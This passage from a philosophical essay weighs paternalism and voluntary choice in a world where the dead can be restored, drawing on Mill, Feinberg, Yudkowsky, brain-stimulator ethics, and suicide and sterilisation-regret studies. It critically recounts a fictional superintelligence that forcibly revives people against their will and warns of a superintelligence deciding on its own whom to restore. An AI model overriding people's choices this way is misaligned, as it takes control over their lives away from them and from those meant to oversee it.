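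Helen did leave instructions, and her daughter wants her back anyway. If the daughter thinks her mother would be better off alive, overriding those instructions would be paternalism. If she is thinking of her own grief, it wouldn't even be that, because it would be for her own benefit, not Helen's. Neither motive gives her the right to decide. But she may know better than anyone whether Helen meant what she wrote, so she would be an important witness.

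A father who refuses revival is a harder case if he has small children, because he has obligations to them. Someone who shared Mill's doubts about legal compulsion might blame him for staying dead but still not think a court should bring him back.

A court would be better placed to decide whether a refusal was genuine. Feinberg imagined a tribunal that would decide whether the choice made by John Doe, the man with the axe, was really his own. A court could do the same for Helen using her letters and evidence from her doctors and friends, although she, unlike Doe, could not speak for herself. If someone had forged her instructions or bullied her into signing them, the court should order her revival.

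The superintelligence would be the worst choice to order a restoration, even if it judged well. It would already hold the backups and the means to use them. If it also decided whose refusal counted, nobody else could stop it from bringing people back at will, which is the kind of power Pettit calls domination.

### Allowing a dangerous choice and offering one

Martin, unlike Helen, needed a superintelligence's help to do what he did. Yudkowsky's *Devil's Offers* (2008) considers a choice like Martin's by discussing a scene from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. The novel is set in a rich society that has powerful artificial minds called Sophotechs and whose first law is that no peaceful activity is forbidden. On the day Phaethon becomes an adult and gains the use of their powers, his father warns him that a grown man can destroy his own memory, judgment or free will in one rash moment,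 and that nobody may then cure him by force.

Yudkowsky objects to Wright's society because the Sophotechs give people temptations they would never have faced by themselves, not because people are free to harm themselves. If someone studied the brain for decades and then altered his own, he would be using a power he had acquired, and stopping him would mean protecting him from himself. But a superintelligence that gave the same power to someone who merely asked for it would be creating the danger. Yudkowsky places a market in such powers somewhere between these two cases.

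The essay suggests that the more destructive an act is, the less outside help people should get with it. For the most dangerous acts, they might even have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, in the hope that by then they would know better than to go ahead. Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people options and do as they asked. The essay attributes the appeal of that idea to a wish for control, like that of someone who drives across the country because he is afraid of flying, even though driving is more dangerous.

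Readers of the essay pointed out that being able to build something from scratch is weak evidence of good judgment. One added that changing a brain is easier than repairing a change that has gone wrong. The test would also favour clever people over wise ones. Still, it rests on a useful distinction. A superintelligence that declines to alter Martin's brain has not overridden him, since he can go on living as he did before, but it would override him if it altered him and later changed him back against his will.

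Another reader compared the problem to changing a computer screen's resolution. If the user does not confirm the new setting within a few seconds, the computer returns to the old one, in case the user can no longer see the screen. Similarly, the alteration that gives Martin his bliss could wear off after a week, and he would decide in his original state whether to repeat it. He would then know what he was choosing, which nobody can know before the first time.

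The distinction does less to settle Helen's case. She will stay dead if others leave her alone, so she needs no gift from them. But if she wants to be certain while she is still alive that no one will restore her, she needs a guarantee, and only whoever could restore her can give her one.

### A machine that will not let people die

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, the restorer never gives such a guarantee. Prime Intellect is a computer with almost unlimited power over matter. Its programming forbids it to let a human come to harm through inaction, and for nearly six hundred years it has let nobody stay dead. Caroline, the heroine, was once dead for fifty-six hours because the machine could not at first work out how to repair her. It then made sure nobody could die in that way again.

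People in the novel can make a contract under which Prime Intellect ignores them for a fixed time, usually some hours. It holds them to the contract even if they change their minds and beg to be released, but it always restores them at the moment of death, so they can never choose to die permanently. Caroline makes these contracts constantly and resents the machine more with every century. Most people in the story are glad to be free of death, and a novel cannot show how many real people would come to feel as Caroline does. But it does show that those who did would have no way out if no death were ever allowed to be final.

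The same machine allows something close to what Martin did. It is not allowed to examine human minds, but it has to obey when someone tells it to stimulate a particular nerve cell. In a later chapter, Williams describes people who found the right cells and have done nothing since but enjoy the result. Prime Intellect is unsure whether they still count as human, and if they don't, it has in a sense let them die.

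Its creator, Lawrence, can see this doubt as a ratio, the effect of acting divided by the effect of doing nothing. The machine has to act when the ratio falls below one. After an open-ended contract turned someone into one of these people, the ratio for such contracts dropped from 1.12 to 0.99. Adding a time limit raised it to 1.06, and the contracts continued.

A rule against letting anyone die would not help Martin, because his body is in perfect health. Prime Intellect also has no good way to tell whether people like him chose freely, because it is not allowed to look into their minds and they no longer care to explain themselves.

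### Asking the same person in two states

Someone who doubts whether Martin really chose his bliss might want to change him back for a day and ask him. Doctors could already do something similar with patients who have brain stimulators. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking these patients about important treatments twice, once with the device on and once with it off.

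According to Meier and D'Sa, stimulation can determine whether a patient is competent to decide at all, as it did for the Dutch patient who became manic when his stimulator was on. The law of England and Wales requires doctors to take all practicable steps to help a patient decide before concluding that she can't. Meier and D'Sa think these steps should include switching the device on or off, even if this is unlikely to help.

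Stimulation can also change what a competent patient chooses. In an invented example, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. The other is harder to endure but might remove it. Ruth feels low with the stimulator on and rejects the harder operation, but when it is off she is more hopeful and feels able to face it. She understands her options equally well both times.

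If Ruth's two answers differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, since she will probably be in that state as she lives with the result. They could follow her latest answer, as the law now does, or her earliest. They could write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could look for a treatment she would accept in both.

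Meier and D'Sa do not choose between these, because the choice depends on what makes a preference authentic, and philosophers disagree about that. Doctors would probably learn the most by showing Ruth her own reasons, but she would always be reading them with the device either on or off, so they write that she has "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to judge. They also insist that doctors may only recommend the check. A competent patient can refuse it and still decide about her treatment.

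If Martin's bliss has left him unable to weigh his options, he could be changed back for a day, much as a stimulator can be switched to find out whether a patient can decide. If he can still reason and says no, nobody may force him. But each of the five methods has a problem when his answers differ between the two states. Relying on his usual state would have favoured the old one after a month of bliss, but will favour the new one after forty years. If the latest answer counts, whoever chooses when to stop asking also chooses the result. The most promising method is to look for an arrangement he accepts in both states, such as a milder alteration, or one that ends every few years so that he can reconsider.

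Feinberg would give more weight to what Martin originally wanted. He cites Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said while he could hear the Sirens. The sailors were right to follow that order rather than his later order to release him, which was the effect of enchantment. Feinberg thinks the earlier choice governs even when both are equally voluntary, if the person deliberately gave up the right to revoke it.

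Feinberg's hardest example comes from Parfit. A young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. Years later, when he has lost his ideals, he asks. Feinberg thinks she is bound by her promise, because her husband foresaw exactly this change. He adds that she might still be right to break it out of pity, if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

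On this view, Martin could have arranged beforehand for someone to change him back after a year, however contented he seemed. If he had instead ordered, after full reflection, that he stay changed, a restored Martin would have no right to remain restored, even if he wanted to. Mill would more naturally listen to the restored Martin, provided Martin could remember the bliss, because this would be the first Martin to have tried both lives.

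A more important difference between Helen's case and Ruth's is that waking Helen to ask whether she wants to be awake already does what she refused, whereas switching off Ruth's stimulator doesn't settle which operation she will have. It also isn't clear what Helen's answer would prove. If she woke from a backup made ten years before her death, she would not remember the reasons for her decision. If she remembered everything, she would have learned what it is like to wake up healthy in a new year, but nothing about what it is like to be dead.

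A superintelligence might try to predict her answer from the backup without waking her, but if it did so by running a complete model of her mind, that might amount to waking her.

So waking her would require a definite reason, such as signs that someone had pressured her, or an earlier agreement that others might ask once. If she then wanted to stay alive, that answer should count, whatever she had signed before. Feinberg's rule about earlier choices would count against her, but his exception for pity would surely apply to a living woman asking for her life. She could also refuse revival again later. If she repeated her refusal, nobody should wake her a second time, because an official who could ask every year would eventually get the yes he wanted.

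### How often people change their minds

How suspicious people should be of a refusal depends partly on how often grave choices turn out to be temporary. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from taking their lives at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. After a follow-up period that Seiden gave as more than 26 years, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The great majority had not gone on to take their lives elsewhere, contrary to what many people had assumed.

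Larger studies of people who went to hospital after harming themselves had similar findings. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) reviewed 177 papers and found that 1.6 per cent of patients died by suicide within a year. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (2026) examined young people after their first hospital visit for self-harm. Within a year, 17.25 per cent had harmed themselves again, 8.33 per cent had attempted suicide, and 0.26 per cent had died by suicide. The risk was highest in the first month.

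The risk of suicide can persist for decades after an attempt. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which followed patients for 37 years, found that suicides continued almost to the end of that period. It also cites a common estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of people who attempt suicide eventually die by suicide, though most such estimates rest on follow-ups of ten years or less.

These figures are encouraging and strongly support stopping someone in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about Helen. People often harm themselves without intending to die. Studies that begin with survivors leave out those who died the first time, who may have been more determined. People who were stopped at the bridge may have been less certain than those who were not. Many people who never make another attempt are glad to be alive, but some may not be. None of the studies tested how voluntary the original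 choice had been, so they cannot show how many people who passed a strict test of voluntariness would later change their minds.

Sterilisation is better evidence of how people feel about a grave choice they have discussed with a doctor beforehand. In *Poststerilization Regret* (1999), Hillis and colleagues reported on 11,232 American women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987 and were interviewed for up to fourteen years afterwards. The estimated chance that a woman had expressed regret within fourteen years was 12.7 per cent overall, 20.3 per cent for those sterilised at 30 or younger, and 5.9 per cent for those sterilised when older. Women who had never had a child were among the least likely to express regret, at about 6 per cent.

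Expressing regret in an interview is a weaker sign than asking for another operation, and some of these women may have wished only that their lives had gone differently. The results also may not apply to other times and places. But they are relevant to the surgeon who turned away a 22-year-old because she might change her mind. Her age was a real reason for caution, but about four in five of the younger women expressed no regret, and if she was childless, her risk of regret may have been lower than he supposed.

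A waiting period of a year would outlast many suicidal crises, which often pass within weeks or months. But regret about sterilisation builds up over many years, as people meet new partners or lose children, so no waiting period that anyone would tolerate could catch most of it.

### Three policies on a guarantee of finality

Whoever controlled restoration could always refuse to guarantee that a choice would be final, agree after a delay and repeated requests, or agree as soon as someone asked.

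Mill's distrust of lifelong commitments seems to favour never granting a permanent refusal of restoration. But someone bound by a lifelong contract can learn from experience that she was wrong to agree to it, and Helen will have no such experience. She also could not use a way out if one were kept open, since someone else would have to wake her first.

Mill's argument is much stronger against a guarantee for Martin. Martin's contentment would be evidence that he had chosen well only if he could still want something else, just as a slave's staying with his master would be evidence only if the slave could leave. The alteration removed Martin's ability to want something else, so forty years of contentment would add no evidence beyond his original request.

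Feinberg objected to a blanket refusal because it overrides some people who have chosen voluntarily. But he accepted one for slavery contracts, preferring a hundred wrongful refusals to one wrongful enslavement. He also observed that a state that won't enforce such a contract is only declining to provide a service, and doesn't forbid anyone to live as another person's servant.

A superintelligence could treat Helen the same way by refusing to promise that it won't wake her, and then never waking her. She would lose only the assurance. But the climber who wants her life to depend on her skill needs that assurance, because she has to know during the climb that nobody will bring her back. And if the superintelligence did wake people who had refused restoration, it would be doing far more than declining a service. Feinberg's applicant for slavery remains free when he is turned down, whereas Helen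 would have to go on living for as long as the superintelligence chose, as Caroline does.

The hundred-to-one figure can serve as a test of whether to grant guarantees at all. Let e be the share of guarantees that would go to people whose choice was not voluntary enough, W the loss when such a person stays dead, and R the loss when a genuine applicant is refused. Granting guarantees does less harm than refusing everyone if

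eW < (1 − e)R

If W is a hundred times R, e must be below 1 in 101, or just under 1 per cent. Someone who thinks an unwanted endless life is a grave loss might set W at only ten times R, and could then accept errors in up to 1 in 11 cases.

Delay helps by lowering e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are in a passing crisis. An interview on the same day identifies 80 of these, so 920 people get their guarantee, 20 of them by mistake. This error rate of 2.2 per cent fails the stricter test. If everyone then has to wait a year and ask twice more, and 18 of the 20 withdraw, the error rate falls to 2 in 902, or 0.2 per cent. The 900 genuine applicants lose a year of certainty, but they are alive and can live as they like in the meantime.

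| Policy | Judged by Mill's reasons | Judged by Feinberg's | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grant a guarantee | Leaves a way out, though a dead person cannot use it herself | Overrides voluntary choices, so it needs proof that no test is reliable enough | People who may have to live on against their will |
| Grant it after a delay and repeated requests | Rests on a judgment that has lasted, made with foresight and deliberation | Fits the rule that irrevocable harms require more voluntariness | Genuine applicants, who have to wait |
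| Grant it at once | Rests on a single judgment, perhaps made on a bad day | Acceptable only if a quick test is as reliable as a slow one | People in a passing crisis, who may never come back |

The second policy is the best of the three for people who want to stay dead. It takes precautions before a commitment, as Mill wanted, and lets a voluntary choice stand, as Feinberg wanted. Granting a guarantee at once would be defensible only if a superintelligence could reliably tell a settled wish from a passing one in a single conversation. Nobody has shown that it could, and the person most in need of protection might be the most insistent. Arneson would object even to the second policy in some cases. If Tom asked three times over a year to die because of the rabbit, he would still be throwing away his life, and a hard paternalist would have the same reason to revive him as to stop him.

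The policy needs a rule for people who die before the year is over and their refusal is confirmed. The restorer could revive them once and let them finish the procedure. The policy should also let Helen cancel her guarantee at any time while she is alive, because cancelling restores an option and harms nobody. The climber may want to give up even this right, since a guarantee she could cancel as she lost her grip would not put her life at risk in the way she wants. Odysseus's sailors would be a precedent for ignoring her if she tried to cancel. But Odysseus expected to survive his voyage and be glad they had ignored him, while she would never be able to thank anyone. Letting her cancel at any time would deny her something she values, but it would spare others from having to ignore her last request.

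### The choices that would stay irreversible

Even with perfect restoration, a few choices would be final, and people would still need to make them as carefully as Feinberg wanted people to make decisions about death.

Deleting a person's last backup is irreversible, at least once she has died. Deletion may give her more security than a promise not to restore her, because a restorer can break a promise but can't use a record that no longer exists. It would also make any mistake permanent, even if someone discovered a year later that her request had been forged. She would have to trust whoever held the copies to delete them all. If someone else deleted them without her consent, the choice would no longer affect only the person making it. If she was already dead and nothing else could revive her, deleting them without her consent would be much like murder.

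A binding guarantee never to restore someone can be as final as the choice it protects. People would have to trust a superintelligence that could release itself from its guarantee, but if it could not, nobody could correct even an obvious fraud. A compromise would be to let a court release it in cases of forgery or coercion, much like the impartial authority that Mill wanted for lifelong obligations. People who asked for finality would then have to accept a small chance that the court would wrongly bring them back.

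Removing the wish to be restored is the easiest of these choices to underestimate, because technology could easily undo the physical change. But once Martin's alteration has taken effect, he will never ask anyone to reverse it, and if he chose it voluntarily, a soft paternalist has no grounds for reversing it without his asking. Any inquiry into his choice therefore has to come beforehand and be as strict as the one for death. The same applies to the man who wants the addictive drug, however good the cure.

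A time limit could make Martin's choice reversible again with little loss to him. If the alteration ended every year and he could renew it only in his original state, he could have as much bliss as he wanted and still be able to stop. He might reply that he wants to be rid of the decision as well as his unhappiness. A renewable alteration could not rid him of the decision, so he would have to pass the strict test for a permanent one.
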